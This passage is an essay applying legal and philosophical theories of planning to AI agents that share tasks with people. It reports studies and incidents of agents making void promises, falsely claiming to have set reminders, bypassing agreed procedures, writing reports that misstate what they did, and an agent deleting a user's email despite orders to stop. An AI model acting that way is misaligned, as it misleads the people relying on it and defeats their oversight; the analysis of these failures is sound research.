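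Law's unplanned character causes the most trouble for Shapiro's claim about rules. He can classify customs that courts apply as plan-like norms, but only if the master plan itself is a plan, and in England, for instance, much of the constitution is custom. His best defence is the version of the painters' story in which Baker picks up a scraper and Charlie takes the brush. Officials might build a master plan bit by bit in the same way, each fitting a part to what the others are doing, without a founding moment or a document. Yet Baker and Charlie knew they were dividing up a job. An official who shapes a rule without noticing, believing he is only following his predecessors, has not designed anything. Shapiro can say such officials accept the resulting arrangement, which is probably true, but his definition requires design as well as acceptance.

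Mellin also argues that the rationality of planning cannot explain law's force, and she rejects a weaker form of the claim about rules. The theory does seem to fail to explain why subjects ought to obey, since the norms of planning apply only to people who have accepted a plan. It better explains what officials who have accepted a plan owe to their own commitments. Schauer also thinks that Shapiro overreaches when he says that law *is* social planning, but he accepts the more modest claims that law helps people plan together and that the need to do so helps explain why law developed.

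None of these objections applies to Shapiro's account of what it is to take part. The clerk in the tax office and the painter with the scraper take part because they treat their own share of the work as settled, leave the others room for theirs, and bring disagreements to whoever has the job of resolving them. They don't have to share the planner's values, or even hope that the plan succeeds. On Shapiro's account, an AI agent doesn't have to share the values of the people it works with either, which matters because it is hard to establish whether it does. It does need to accept a part, and how it acts when a more attractive option turns up, or when it could easily take over someone else's task, gives some evidence of whether it has.

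## Adopting a plan: can an AI agent make a plan its own?

Suppose an AI agent and a colleague, Maria, are organising a workshop. On Monday they agree that the agent will book a room by Thursday and that Maria will order the food. Their messages are in the agent's context, the agent has replied "I'll book the room", and on Wednesday it books one. All of this could be true even if the agent has not adopted the plan. To adopt it, the agent must take the plan as settling its own part and leave Maria room to do hers.

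The agent's context may also contain the caterer's delivery schedule and the plan for last year's workshop. The agent can use both to predict what will happen, but neither determines what it is to do. Saying "I will" is only slightly better evidence that the agent has adopted the plan, because a language model readily produces those words in reply to a request, whether or not it then acts. Even booking the room may not be a result of the agreement, since the agent may have a standing instruction to reserve a room whenever a meeting appears in the calendar, and would have booked this one if Maria had never written. An agent that has adopted the plan may still fail to get a room because other people have taken them all.

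Whether the agent has adopted the plan depends on how it would have acted if things had gone differently. Bratman's norms for intentions and Shapiro's conditions for accepting a plan can help identify which alternative situations to consider.

### Checks for adoption

For the workshop agent, the norms come down to five checks.

1. *Conflicting options.* The agreement should close some options. If someone asks the agent to spend the room budget on a speaker's flight, it should refuse or point out the conflict, without reopening the question of whether to hold the workshop.
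2. *Means.* The agent should find out what the booking requires, such as the number of guests, while there is still time to act on the answer.
3. *Persistence.* The plan should survive unrelated work and small temptations. After two days of answering emails the agent should still book the room, even if it would be easier to tell Maria that rooms are usually free on the day.
4. *Good reasons.* If the workshop moves online, the agent should drop the booking and tell Maria.
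5. *Room for partners.* If the agent finds a cheaper caterer, it can pass on the name, but it should not place the order.

An agent that never changes its plans passes the persistence check but fails the check on whether it responds to good reasons, so a tester has to give it both good and bad reasons to change its plans.

Passing once proves little, since the agent might have done the same without the agreement. A tester can check by running two copies with the same facts, one that has agreed to book the room and one that has merely read that the building's office will probably reserve one. Unlike the other copy, the one that agreed needs to know how many guests are coming and should ask, just as Bratman's traveller has to think about how to reach the airport.

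A test of persistence compares the agent with a fresh copy that has made no agreement. Suppose the agent and Maria have settled on a room in the library, and a slightly brighter one then becomes free. The fresh copy takes the brighter room. If the agent that made the agreement also switches, it may be deciding everything afresh at each step, treating the agreement as one more piece of text to consider. If it keeps the library room when the gain from switching is small but switches when the gain is large, the agreement is functioning partly as an intention.

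Results like these, over many situations, would be good evidence that something in the agent functions as an accepted plan. They would not show whether the agent experiences anything, or guarantee that it would act the same way in situations very unlike the test. People break plans they have adopted, so a single lapse is only weak evidence that the agent has not adopted the plan, but a lapse every time a shortcut is available is much stronger evidence.

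### Promises that are void when made

Some promises fail as soon as they are made because the speaker has no means of keeping them. Suppose Maria asks a chatbot to remind her tomorrow about the caterer's deadline, and it answers, "Sure, I'll remind you at 9 am." If the chatbot runs only when a user writes to it, she will get no reminder unless she happens to write at nine.

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise to act after the current reply when nothing in the agent's tools or its surrounding program can carry out the action. It defines a commitment as an action that one party owes another, under some condition and within some period, unless something releases it. It also follows Searle in holding that a promise is defective if the speaker cannot do the thing promised. When the chatbot answers Maria, its configuration already determines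 whether it can remind her. Its promise is therefore void from the start, whereas a broken promise is one that the speaker could have kept.

An agent's promise can be void because the agent has no tool for the job, as when it promises to email a summary but has no access to email. The agent may also not be running at the promised time, or the job may fall to somebody else, as when the agent says a colleague will call back but has no way to ask one.

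An agent that has a scheduler still has to use it. Tang and colleagues call a promise *anchored* if the agent calls a suitable tool in the same reply, for example to create the reminder. This fits Bratman's norm of means-end coherence well. An agent that will not run again on its own has until the end of its current reply to settle the means.

To measure how often models get this wrong, Tang and colleagues assembled 293 requests that invite a promise, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." They tested models on these requests in five setups. One had no tools, and another had basic tools such as a clock, a calculator and a document search, none of which lets an agent act later. The other three each added one thing to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way of passing tickets to human staff.

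Four small open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, failed in 45.9% of replies when they had no tools and no information about when they would run. They made an empty commitment in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have done something, such as setting a reminder, in another 8.7%. Failure rates for the four models ranged from 35.5% to 59.7%. In most of the other replies, the models honestly said they could not do the task or told the user how to get it done.

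The exact failure rate depends on the requests and on the automatic checker that scored the replies. Tang and colleagues had to write 153 of the requests from templates, because people rarely ask chatbots to act later, and the models failed about twice as often on these as on requests taken from voice-assistant commands. The checker tended to count honest replies as empty promises. When they compared it with human labels and resolved every such disagreement in the models' favour, the failure rate was still at least 31.5%.

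The models had not been told that they would not run again, which might excuse their failures. So Tang and colleagues also tried adding a short paragraph of facts, including the sentence "You cannot act between messages or after this conversation ends." The failure rate fell to 25.0%. The remaining failures are harder to excuse, because the promise now conflicts with a fact in the same context. A person who plans to do what they know to be impossible violates Bratman's norm of consistency, and the models did something very similar in the replies that still failed.

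With a scheduler available, the small models failed in 14.8% of replies, and the paragraph of facts made no difference. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for a detail such as the time, the models made no scheduler call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one. Tang and colleagues write that promises without the enabling call remain in every model, but with the same exclusion, one of the four, Gemma, made none when it had the scheduler. A stricter instruction to schedule an action or not promise it cut failures by only 4.4 percentage points in this setup, and it made the models refuse more reminders that they could have set. A program that rewrote faulty replies cut failures by 12.5 points, but it did so by withdrawing the promise, so the user still got no reminder.

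A much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4% of replies with no tools and in 1.7% once it had the paragraph of facts. It never falsely claimed to have done something in 5,860 replies, and when it had a scheduler, it failed to make the necessary call for only 1.2% of its promises. GPT-6.1 Sol also scored every reply, including its own, so its results are less certain than those of the small models. The difference is still large enough to suggest that void promises are mostly a weakness of small models, which many deployed assistants use.

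### Do plans last?

An agent that can keep its promise still has to remember to act on it at the right time. Psychologists call this prospective memory, as opposed to memory of what has already happened. *TriggerBench* (2026) compares the two in language models given long contexts. At 100,000 tokens (word-pieces), about the length of a novel, the models could still retrieve a stored fact almost perfectly when asked, but their ability to act on a stored intention without a prompt had declined sharply. An agent might therefore recite the agreement with Maria word for word and still not book the room.

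*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel 2026) tests this over a simulated week. It adapts Virtual Week, a board game in which psychologists give people errands to remember while they move through ordinary days. At each of 80 steps, the agent reads a short scene, chooses an everyday activity such as making toast, and decides whether any earlier task is now due. A task may be due at a given time (taking medicine at nine in the evening) or after a given event (booking an appointment when a slot opens). Some events appear only if the agent checks for them, for example in its email. The menu also contains decoys, and some tasks change or lapse during the week.

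The score penalises both forgetting and acting at random. It is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of due tasks the agent carried out, FP the number of actions that were not due, and FN the number of due tasks it missed. Eight models scored 60.0% on average without help. Letting them switch periodic reminders on or off raised the average to 65.1%, with GPT-5.4 scoring highest at 79.1%. When the reminders came automatically every half hour, the models took more than twice as many actions that were not due.

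The models did worst on the tasks most relevant to adoption. In every setup, they carried out on average no more than half of the tasks they had heard about on an earlier day, and no more than half of those whose details had changed. Keeping a to-do list cut wrong actions by a third, but models with a list did slightly worse on the tasks from earlier days. That difference may be chance, since there were only seven such tasks in the week. Still, a written record is the usual remedy, and it did not solve the problem. Newer models than GPT-5.4 would probably do better. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes a memory method for agents and tests it on PM-Bench and on a benchmark in which agents have to anticipate needs that no one has mentioned. Anticipating needs is useful, but it does not involve agreeing to anything.

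Temptation, like distraction, can threaten a plan. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, studied a common temptation for agents, which is to use a quicker method than the one they agreed to. In the paper's opening example, an auditor tells an AI assistant to open fifty files one by one. The assistant agrees, then summarises them all with a single command. Shin tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and reports that under the default wording none of them followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure and then bypassed it in all ten of its sessions.

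That headline result is probably too harsh, because Shin gives the default wording only as "check these files", which hardly specifies a method. When the instruction was "do NOT batch read", four of the six models complied in 90% to 100% of cases, though GPT-4o never did. The failure in another of Shin's tasks is harder to excuse. The models had to find and mask personal data before analysing a file, and they skipped this step in 96% of sessions, although they had no batch command to use as a shortcut. But when the procedure was to record a reason for each decision, they followed it 97% of the time. Shin suggests that training rewards visible explanations but not invisible precautions.

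In Shapiro's terms, these models may have accepted the plan only down to a certain level of detail, agreeing to check the files but treating the method as theirs to choose. But they had said otherwise, and Maria would reasonably have relied on what they said. After a single complaint, the models followed the file-reading procedure in all 30 sessions where Shin tried this, so they were able to follow it, but agreeing to it had not been enough to make them do so. Because the models are old by the standards of late 2026 and the study has a single author, it is more useful for isolating a kind of failure than for measuring how common that failure is now.

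Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied what agents do with their own plans in ordinary use. They analysed 5,851 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. In 2,646 of these, the agent had stated a plan that could be compared with the log of its actions. The researchers sorted planned steps and logged actions into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They measured how far the log departed from the plan as 1 − LCS/|P|, where |P| is the number of steps in the plan and LCS is the length of the longest series of planned steps that also appears, in the same order, in the log. The result is 0 if the agent took every planned step in order and 1 if it took none of them. On average, the departure was 0.357 and agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps.

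Departing from a plan is often the right thing to do. A coding agent that opens a file and finds that the bug is somewhere else should change its plan, and Bratman's norm of stability allows for that. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, how far an agent departed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later had to correct its code. The agents' final reports are more worrying. When an agent had kept to its plan, its report matched its actions, but the further it had strayed, the more the report resembled the original plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stress that this does not show any intent to mislead, and the comparison is coarse, since a typical report made four claims about 59 actions. But a partner who has arranged their own work around the plan needs to know about these changes. The reports are also poor evidence of adoption, so anyone running the checks should read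 the log.

### Three views of machine participants

Zhang and Varshney (2025), in *Conceptualizing Agency*, deny that a person can share an intention with an AI system at all, so even an agent that passed every check would not convince them. They build on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that people acting intentionally know what they are doing, and why, without having to observe themselves.

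1. To act intentionally is to be able to give reasons to others who can understand and challenge them.
2. In joint action, someone who does not know the whole plan can defer to someone who does, as sailors in a storm defer to their captain.
3. People can defer in this way, and share an intention, only if they recognise one another as conscious subjects.
4. An AI system is not conscious, and modelling people's minds, however accurately, is no substitute.
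5. So nobody can share an intention with an AI system.

In their example, a playwright replaces an actor with a program that reads the lines aloud. The program may read well, but it has no understanding of putting on a play, so they conclude that the playwright is now working alone with a tool.

The fourth step is the obvious one to question, and Zhang and Varshney list better grounds for it as future work. Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, defend a similar claim with more caution. They think a commitment involves an inner affirmation, which an agent without experience could only imitate. They reserve "social partnership" for conscious agents, but allow that a conscious machine could qualify. For planning, however, the third step is weaker. Shapiro's bookkeeper in Omaha and line installer in Los Angeles take part in one shared plan, even though they have never heard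 of each other and so cannot recognise each other as anything. If the argument succeeds, it shows that an AI agent cannot be to the playwright what the actor was, but it does not show that the agent cannot book a room as its part of a plan.

An agent might keep its plan only as long as the text of the plan stays in its context. On Zhang and Varshney's view, this makes no difference, because an agent with a perfect memory would be no more conscious than one that forgets everything. You can still cook dinner with a person who has severe memory loss and works from a notebook. Their view may be right about companionship, but it doesn't help Maria decide which of two agents to trust with the booking.

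Functionalists hold that a state counts as an intention because of what it does, whatever it consists of. Shapiro's account of shared agency invites a similar view, since it is also based on roles. On this view, a machine has an intention if one of its states does what an intention does.

1. A state is an intention if it rules out options, prompts planning about means and resists reconsideration.
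2. People's attitudes to a plan make it shared if they coordinate action and planning and provide a way to settle conflicts.
3. States of very different kinds can do these jobs.
4. In some AI agents, the model and the notes in its context do these jobs together.
5. So those agents adopt plans and can share them.

Robotics researchers mostly take something like this for granted. Schmidt and Loidolt find three assumptions throughout research on robots that cooperate with people: that information processing can model shared intentions, that humans and machines can share them, and that sharing them makes what they do a joint action. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency in general similarly. They list seven capacities, including having goals, planning, learning and working without outside control, and argue that these form a "functional kind" because together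 they enable a system to pursue a goal over time. They count even a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, though one with very modest capacities.

The third step of the functionalist argument goes further than Shapiro does, because he discusses only people's intentions and does not show that something else could stand in for one. For that, the functionalist has to rely on Bratman's account of what an intention does in a single planner, and Bratman was ready to discuss artificial planners in those terms. A calendar program would not count as adopting a plan on this view, though a critic might object that it would, since it "remembers" the workshop and sends a reminder on the day. That is the only one of an intention's jobs that the program does. It would accept two meetings in the same room at the same hour, and it would send the reminder even after Maria had moved the workshop online.

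For the functionalist, the agent that depends on its context has adopted the plan for as long as the text is there and guides what it does. The results on prospective memory show that text can be there without guiding anything. If the surrounding program then cuts the text to save space, the agent has not reconsidered the plan but has, in effect, forgotten it, so it has not violated the norm of stability. The functionalist may also count the stored notes as part of the agent, which would make it resemble the person with the notebook. In that case the operator could replace the model, and the new one would read the notes and carry on. Shapiro's account of offices makes it less odd to say that one planner adopted the plan and another now has the intention, since the agent's job could be an office that successive models hold.

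In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby (2023) look for a position between treating machines as tools and treating them as full partners. Their argument has these steps.

1. Young children and some animals seem to act jointly with others, although they lack the rich network of beliefs that Davidson thought intentional action required.
2. Searle held that only living things have intentions, but the way in which living things manage to act may be just one way of doing so.
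3. Agency therefore comes in degrees, and the partners in a joint action need not all meet the same conditions.
4. Some artificial systems reason well about means, though they do not choose or evaluate ends.
5. So people and machines can act jointly in a minimal, asymmetric way, with the people supplying the ends.

They recommend treating such a system as fully rational about means and as having no view at all about ends.

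Strasser and Wilby see a difficulty in Bratman's requirement that everyone in a cooperative activity intend its end. In their example, two people making hollandaise sauce are not really collaborating if one of them does so at gunpoint. Shapiro's example of alienated painters removes much of the difficulty, because the painters freely accepted the work and take part without intending its end. An AI agent with no ends of its own would be an extreme case of something already common among employees. But Baker, one of the painters, keeps scraping because he is paid, while the agent's reason for continuing has to come from its training and instructions.

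The claim about means is less accurate today. Chai and Railton, in a version of their paper updated in July 2026, agree that people still set most of the goals of AI agents and that the agents then form their own sub-goals. But an agent is not fully rational about means if it promises a reminder and never calls the scheduler, or if it forgets a task overnight.

Saying that adoption comes in degrees can also avoid the question, unless we specify what varies by degree. Chai and Railton suggest giving agents profiles on several dimensions instead of a single ranking, and the five checks can serve as the dimensions for adoption. An agent may be good at ruling out conflicting options and working out means but poor at persistence. Schmidt and Loidolt offer a different scale. When a person and a machine pursue a goal that the person has set, they call it *collaboration* if the designers have anticipated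 everything the machine might do, and *cooperation* if the designers have not. An agent built on a language model falls under cooperation, so its partners cannot infer its behaviour from its design and have to test it.

On the graded view, the agent that depends on its context is a partial participant, and its partners have to supply what it lacks. On Monday it can take on the job of booking the room immediately, because the whole job fits into one run. It can take on booking the room by Thursday only if Maria, or a program set up for the purpose, makes sure that a later run happens in time and starts with the agreement in its context.

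## How much discretion a plan leaves to the one who carries it out

An agent can accept its part in a plan without knowing what that part requires. Plans are partial, so whoever carries one out has to fill in details and sometimes decide whether the wording covers a case nobody thought of.

Suppose a company wants to close an old file server. Helen, its administrator, agrees on a plan with an AI agent.

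1. The agent lists the folders in use.
2. It copies the listed folders to new storage.
3. It compares the copies with the originals.
4. It erases the old disk.
5. It sends the staff the new address.

Just before step four, the agent notices a folder of 300 files that it hasn't copied because the folder isn't on the list. Step four is to erase the disk, which would destroy the files. The agent could erase the disk anyway, since that is the agreed step. It could copy the files first, since the purpose of the plan was to move the company's files. Or it could stop and ask Helen.

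### Reading a plan by the trust behind it

Shapiro devotes roughly half of *Legality* to legal interpretation, where judges face a similar choice. A judge can read a statute by its literal wording, by what lawmakers intended or by its purpose, and these methods can give different results in the same case. Judges therefore need a way to choose among them, and Shapiro calls the theory of that choice "meta-interpretation".

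Shapiro rules out choosing whichever method of interpreting a plan gives the morally best result, because people should not have to reconsider whether to holiday in Mexico to know whether they are planning to. He extends this point to systems of plans, where the interpretation of one plan cannot depend on a question that another plan in the system was meant to settle.

Shapiro proposes that the choice should depend on trust. People leave discretion in a plan when they trust whoever will carry it out, and remove it when they don't. Abel, who hired the two painters, might tell an experienced painter to sort out the front of the house but give a novice a list of surfaces and tools. The list makes up for Abel's doubts about the novice. A novice who reads it freely, for its purpose, takes the discretion that Abel withheld. Shapiro calls the distribution of trust and distrust in a legal system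 its "economy of trust". Officials whom the system trusts may read the law for its purpose, while those it distrusts should probably keep close to the words.

Shapiro describes two ways to judge how far an official deserves trust. Under the God's-eye method, officials assess their own competence and interpret the rules as freely as they think they deserve to. Under the Planners' method, they defer to the assessment of the people who designed the system. Shapiro favours the Planners' method, since an overconfident judge using the God's-eye method would give herself powers that the designers meant to deny her. But he requires it only in "authority systems", where officials accept the rules because they think the makers have superior moral judgment. In an "opportunistic" system, officials accept the rules because they think them good, whoever made them. Shapiro thinks the United States has an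 authority system, though he gives little evidence for this.

An interpreter in an authority system settles on a method in these steps.

1. *Specification.* The interpreter asks what competence and character each method demands. Reading for purpose usually demands more than reading literally.
2. *Extraction.* From the structure of the system, and if necessary its history, the interpreter works out how competent and trustworthy the planners thought the various officials were, and which aims the planners entrusted to them.
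3. *Evaluation.* The interpreter picks the method that best serves those aims, supposing that the officials have the competence and character that the planners credited them with.

Because of the supposition in the last step, even an excellent judge has to read narrowly in a distrustful system. Shapiro adds that plans also manage conflict, and that officials should read a plan more narrowly the more its planners were competing with one another. If two parties compromised on a statute, a judge who reads it broadly to serve its "purpose" may give one side something it had conceded.

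### Who was trusted, and who decides

Shapiro is a positivist, so he wants extraction to be an inquiry into facts about what the planners believed. But a legal system is the work of many people over many generations, and their views about whom to trust conflict. Shapiro accepts that the interpreter has to combine these views into one rational whole. He advises holding the most recent judgments fixed and revising the older ones as little as possible. Deciding what makes the whole rational still seems to require the interpreter's own view of what is sensible or fair.

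A review of the book in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, presses this point. If a terrorist plans to blow up a bridge, the content of the plan is plausibly whatever he intends. No one person's intentions fix the content of the law in that way, so interpreters have to construct the plan by deciding whose decisions count and how much weight each deserves. The reviewer thinks that the right answers depend partly on moral facts. An old decision may count, for example, because people reasonably came to expect that it would. Shapiro agrees that interpreters need values to construct the plan, but says they should use the legal system's values, not their own. The reviewer replies that interpreters face the same choices when they decide which values the system has.

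It is also unclear who the planners are. The US Supreme Court established its own power to review legislation in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), and constitutional courts in several European countries have declared some principles immune from amendment. These courts enlarged their own discretion, and other officials now treat the result as part of the system. Shapiro can say that the changes became part of the master plan once officials accepted them. But then a judge who oversteps today may later count as one of the planners, which makes it hard to use the planners' trust to limit judges.

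Both objections seem right about old constitutions, but they have much less force against a plan that two parties made last week, when one of them can easily be reached by phone.

### Should the agent erase the disk?

How much Helen trusts the agent should be fairly easy to find out. In one version of the story, she doesn't trust it much. She has checked the folder list herself, limited the agent to a few commands, and told it to get her approval for anything unexpected. In the other, the agent has handled a dozen such moves, and she has told it to get the company off the old server by Friday and deal with whatever comes up.

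If the agent erases the disk without mentioning the folder, it in effect decides that the files aren't worth saving, and Helen's distrust was a reason to keep it from making that decision. A distrusted official does keep to the words of an instruction, and erasing the folder might be right. Helen may have left it off the list on purpose, say because it holds old customer records that the company has a duty to destroy. But she may equally have missed it, and the agent can't tell which. Silent erasure is even worse in the high-trust version, because dealing with surprises was part of the agent's job.

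If Helen places high trust in the agent, rescuing the files is reasonable. The agent copies them to a marked folder in the new storage, checks the copies, erases the old disk and tells Helen what it did. If she didn't want the files, she can delete them. If she places low trust in the agent, it takes over a decision she kept for herself by rescuing the files, and if they are customer records due for destruction, it has made a new copy of them. Shapiro holds that when the law doesn't settle a case and a judge decides it, the judge is making a further plan, no longer applying the old one. An agent that improvises is doing the same, so it needs some authority to plan.

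In the low-trust version, the agent should ask, as Helen has told it to. In the high-trust version, asking about every stray file would defeat the purpose of delegating, but the stakes here may justify one question. Suppose the agent is 95% sure the files are rubbish, wrongly erasing them would cost the company $20,000, and waiting for an answer costs $100. Erasing without asking then has an expected cost of 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000, ten times the cost of asking. If the possible loss were only $1,000, the expected cost would be $50, and a trusted agent could reasonably erase the files without asking. A distrusted agent should not do this calculation, because the 95% is its own estimate of how good its judgment is, and relying on that estimate would be using the God's-eye method on a small scale.

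Asking is less useful to judges than to AI agents, because a court normally has to decide the case in front of it, although a legal system could make judges refer hard cases to the legislature. An agent can usually ask the person who made the plan. If that person distrusts the agent, the agent has a reason to stop and ask when the plan doesn't clearly cover a step, but only rarely a reason to carry out a doubtful step to the letter.

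The agent's permissions are a poor guide to how much Helen trusts it. It may be able to erase disks only because every administrator account can. Shapiro counts the planners' views about trust only if those views helped cause the design, so a default setting nobody thought about is not evidence of trust.

### Written scopes of autonomy

Companies that build agents have started to write rules for such cases. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has a section on acting within "an agreed-upon scope of autonomy", which OpenAI added that September. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI compares the assistant to a consultant who works for a client under a scope of work.

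The scope sets which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, such as money spent or data accessed, and when the assistant must pause for approval. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London, using a saved travel account for everything. Before booking, the assistant lists what it will reserve, proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours, and asks whether that is right. OpenAI wants such scopes recorded in a form that a program can check, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. Each scope also has a timer, after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope. If the assistant delegates work to other agents, it must make sure they keep to the same scope and obey any request to stop.

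The assistant must stay strictly within the scope, even when it thinks going outside it would serve the user better. If it cannot finish the task within the scope, or could do much better with a wider one, it has to tell the user and ask for approval. OpenAI also wants the assistant to consider the intent behind an instruction rather than obey it literally, but the assistant may not pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically imply. For example, it can advise a user on a quarrel with a colleague, but it must not message the colleague on its own initiative. If the user seems to have made a mistake, the assistant should check before doing anything costly.

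Under these rules, Helen's agent should stop before step four and ask, unless the scope already covers stray files. OpenAI also recommends backups and dry runs before any irreversible action. In one of its examples, which is quite close to Helen's case, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of old promotional emails. The approved reply offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotional emails so that the user can recover them. OpenAI wants the assistant to check even though the user explicitly asked for deletion.

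OpenAI and Shapiro agree that an agent's limits should depend on what the planner has granted, not on the agent's confidence in itself. For Shapiro, a trusted official may read the same text more freely, whereas under the *Model Spec* a trusted assistant gets a wider scope but has to keep to it just as strictly. Shapiro's official also has to reconstruct the planners' trust from texts and history, while OpenAI wants the two parties to state it at the start. That avoids most of the trouble with extraction, but a scope can be implicit in a product's design, and then the assistant has to work out what the designers had in mind.

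The *Model Spec* also settles whether those who carry out a plan can become its makers, a question that the courts left open. It ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's fixed rules above the instructions of developers (the firms that build products on its models), and developers above users. The assistant's own earlier messages carry no authority. A court can widen its powers by precedent, but an assistant that once deleted stray files without objection gains no permission to do it again. OpenAI says it modeled its rules on the consultant's contract and the security principle of "least privilege", under which a program gets only the access it needs. The rules probably resemble Shapiro's theory because both address a similar problem.

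OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models need to understand human intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people want. This context gives the model more evidence of an instruction's purpose, but not necessarily more freedom to act, since the model can use the same evidence to conclude that it should ask.

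Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar". Mowshowitz's main complaint is that in many of the new examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so readers learn little from them about difficult cases. The older edition's promotional email example partly shares this weakness, because the user is there to answer and archiving has almost no downside. Helen's case would be harder if she were on a flight, the server lease ran out at midnight and the new storage were full.

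### Do agents keep to what people have approved?

OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition that its models did not yet fully behave as described. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports on research from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, published that October, that measured one such failure. In 19.2% of cases across thousands of test runs, agents exceeded the authority their users had granted.

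That figure is about authority in general, not about plans that a user has read and approved. Approval might help, since an approved plan is usually more explicit than a request. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, can show its plan at the start so that the user can correct it while the model works. But an agent may not follow the plan it states, as the coding agents that skipped planned steps showed. Skipping a step is also a different failure from taking an unauthorised action. Helen could put up with an agent that forgot to send round the new address more easily than with one that erased a disk without permission.

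In the article's main case, the instruction was easy to interpret. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing without her approval. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and her instruction was apparently lost when the system compressed the mail to fit the model's context. The agent started deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to halt it.

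Yue's instruction left the agent no discretion and plainly expressed her distrust. The agent seems to have overstepped because the instruction was no longer in the model's context. When she later asked whether it remembered the instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated it. But her question had just repeated the instruction, so the answer is weak evidence that the agent knew of it while deleting. The scope record that OpenAI describes could prevent this kind of failure if the email program itself checked the record and refused to delete anything without approval, because the limit would then hold even if the model had forgotten it.

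Such checks can also become too frequent. OpenAI warns against scopes so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, because people then start confirming everything out of habit. If Helen has clicked "approve" forty times that morning, her approval of step four is little evidence that she meant the 300 files to go.

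## Making plans fit together: teamwork models and coding agents

Helen's agent was carrying out one person's plan and could ask her when in doubt. When several agents carry out parts of a plan at the same time, each also has to keep track of the others, because one agent's discovery may make another's work useless. Computer scientists took up this problem around 1990 because they wanted to build machines that could work in teams. They borrowed from philosophers such as Searle and Bratman, but they needed definitions exact enough to specify a program.

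### A duty to tell one's partner

*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) opens by contrasting drivers in ordinary traffic, who coordinate through signs and rules but are not a team, with drivers in a convoy, who are. A year earlier, in *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) had asked what a convoy has that ordinary traffic lacks.

In their example, one driver leads another until the follower knows his way home. The convoy can fall apart even if each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If the leader realises that he doesn't know where the follower lives, he has to give up his intention, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. If the follower recognises his neighbourhood, he may pull over to enjoy the scenery without signalling. The possibility of such private discoveries can break up the convoy even when nobody makes one.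 If the follower stops with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way and drive on.

Levesque and colleagues begin their definition with a single agent. Let p be a state of affairs, such as the follower being home, and let q be the reason for wanting it. An agent has p as a *persistent goal* if it believes that p is not yet true, wants p to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds.

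A team's goal cannot be defined simply by replacing "it believes" with "they mutually believe" in the individual definition, because one partner may learn something privately. (Mutual belief resembles the common knowledge in Bratman's account, except that the belief may be false.) A leader who discovers that p is impossible must drop it as a goal, so the two partners no longer share it. But the definition requires them to keep the goal until they mutually believe that p is impossible, and the follower does not yet know this. Two drivers could therefore never have a joint commitment of this kind if private discoveries were possible, as they nearly always are.

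Levesque and colleagues solve this with a weaker attitude. An agent has p as a *weak goal* if it is still pursuing p, or if it has concluded that p is achieved or impossible and wants to make that a mutual belief. They then use weak goals to define a *joint persistent goal* between two agents.

1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want p to become true.
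3. They go on mutually believing that each has p at least as a weak goal, until they mutually believe that p is true, that p never will be, or that q no longer holds.

A partner who privately finds the goal achieved or impossible may stop pursuing it, but then has a duty to tell the other. The follower who recognises his street has to signal, and until he does, the leader goes on assuming that he is behind. The 1990 definition also lets the partners drop a goal once both openly believe it is pointless, but it does not cover a partner who discovers this alone. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, drawing on Cohen and Levesque's work, sets out a later version of the theory that extends the duty to that case. If the follower was going home for a party and hears that it has been cancelled, he has to tell the leader.

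Bratman's later condition makes each person's intention depend on the other's, other things being equal. Under a joint persistent goal, by contrast, the leader cannot drop the goal merely because he suspects the follower has dropped it. Levesque and colleagues admit that this may seem odd, since he may be driving for nothing, but they give two reasons for it. The follower has a duty to tell him if the effort is futile, so he will find out eventually. And many joint projects would collapse needlessly if partners quit at the first doubt.

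The definition sets demanding conditions on what the partners believe. Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that partners can always reach mutual belief eventually, which is false if the two drivers lose sight of each other for good. They suggest using q for such cases, for instance by agreeing on an expiry date. Suspicion is harder to deal with, because the partners have no joint commitment if either doubts the other, or merely thinks that the other doubts him, even if both go on to do their parts. Ludwig's desperate group, who act together with little faith in one another, would not meet the definition.

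Joint action may also not require mutual belief. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, give examples of agents acting jointly without it, and they identify a variant, "action-stamped" common belief, that is in a sense both necessary and sufficient. Roughly, each agent must have the belief when it acts, so the agents need not all have it at the same time. This suits software agents, which often read their messages at different times.

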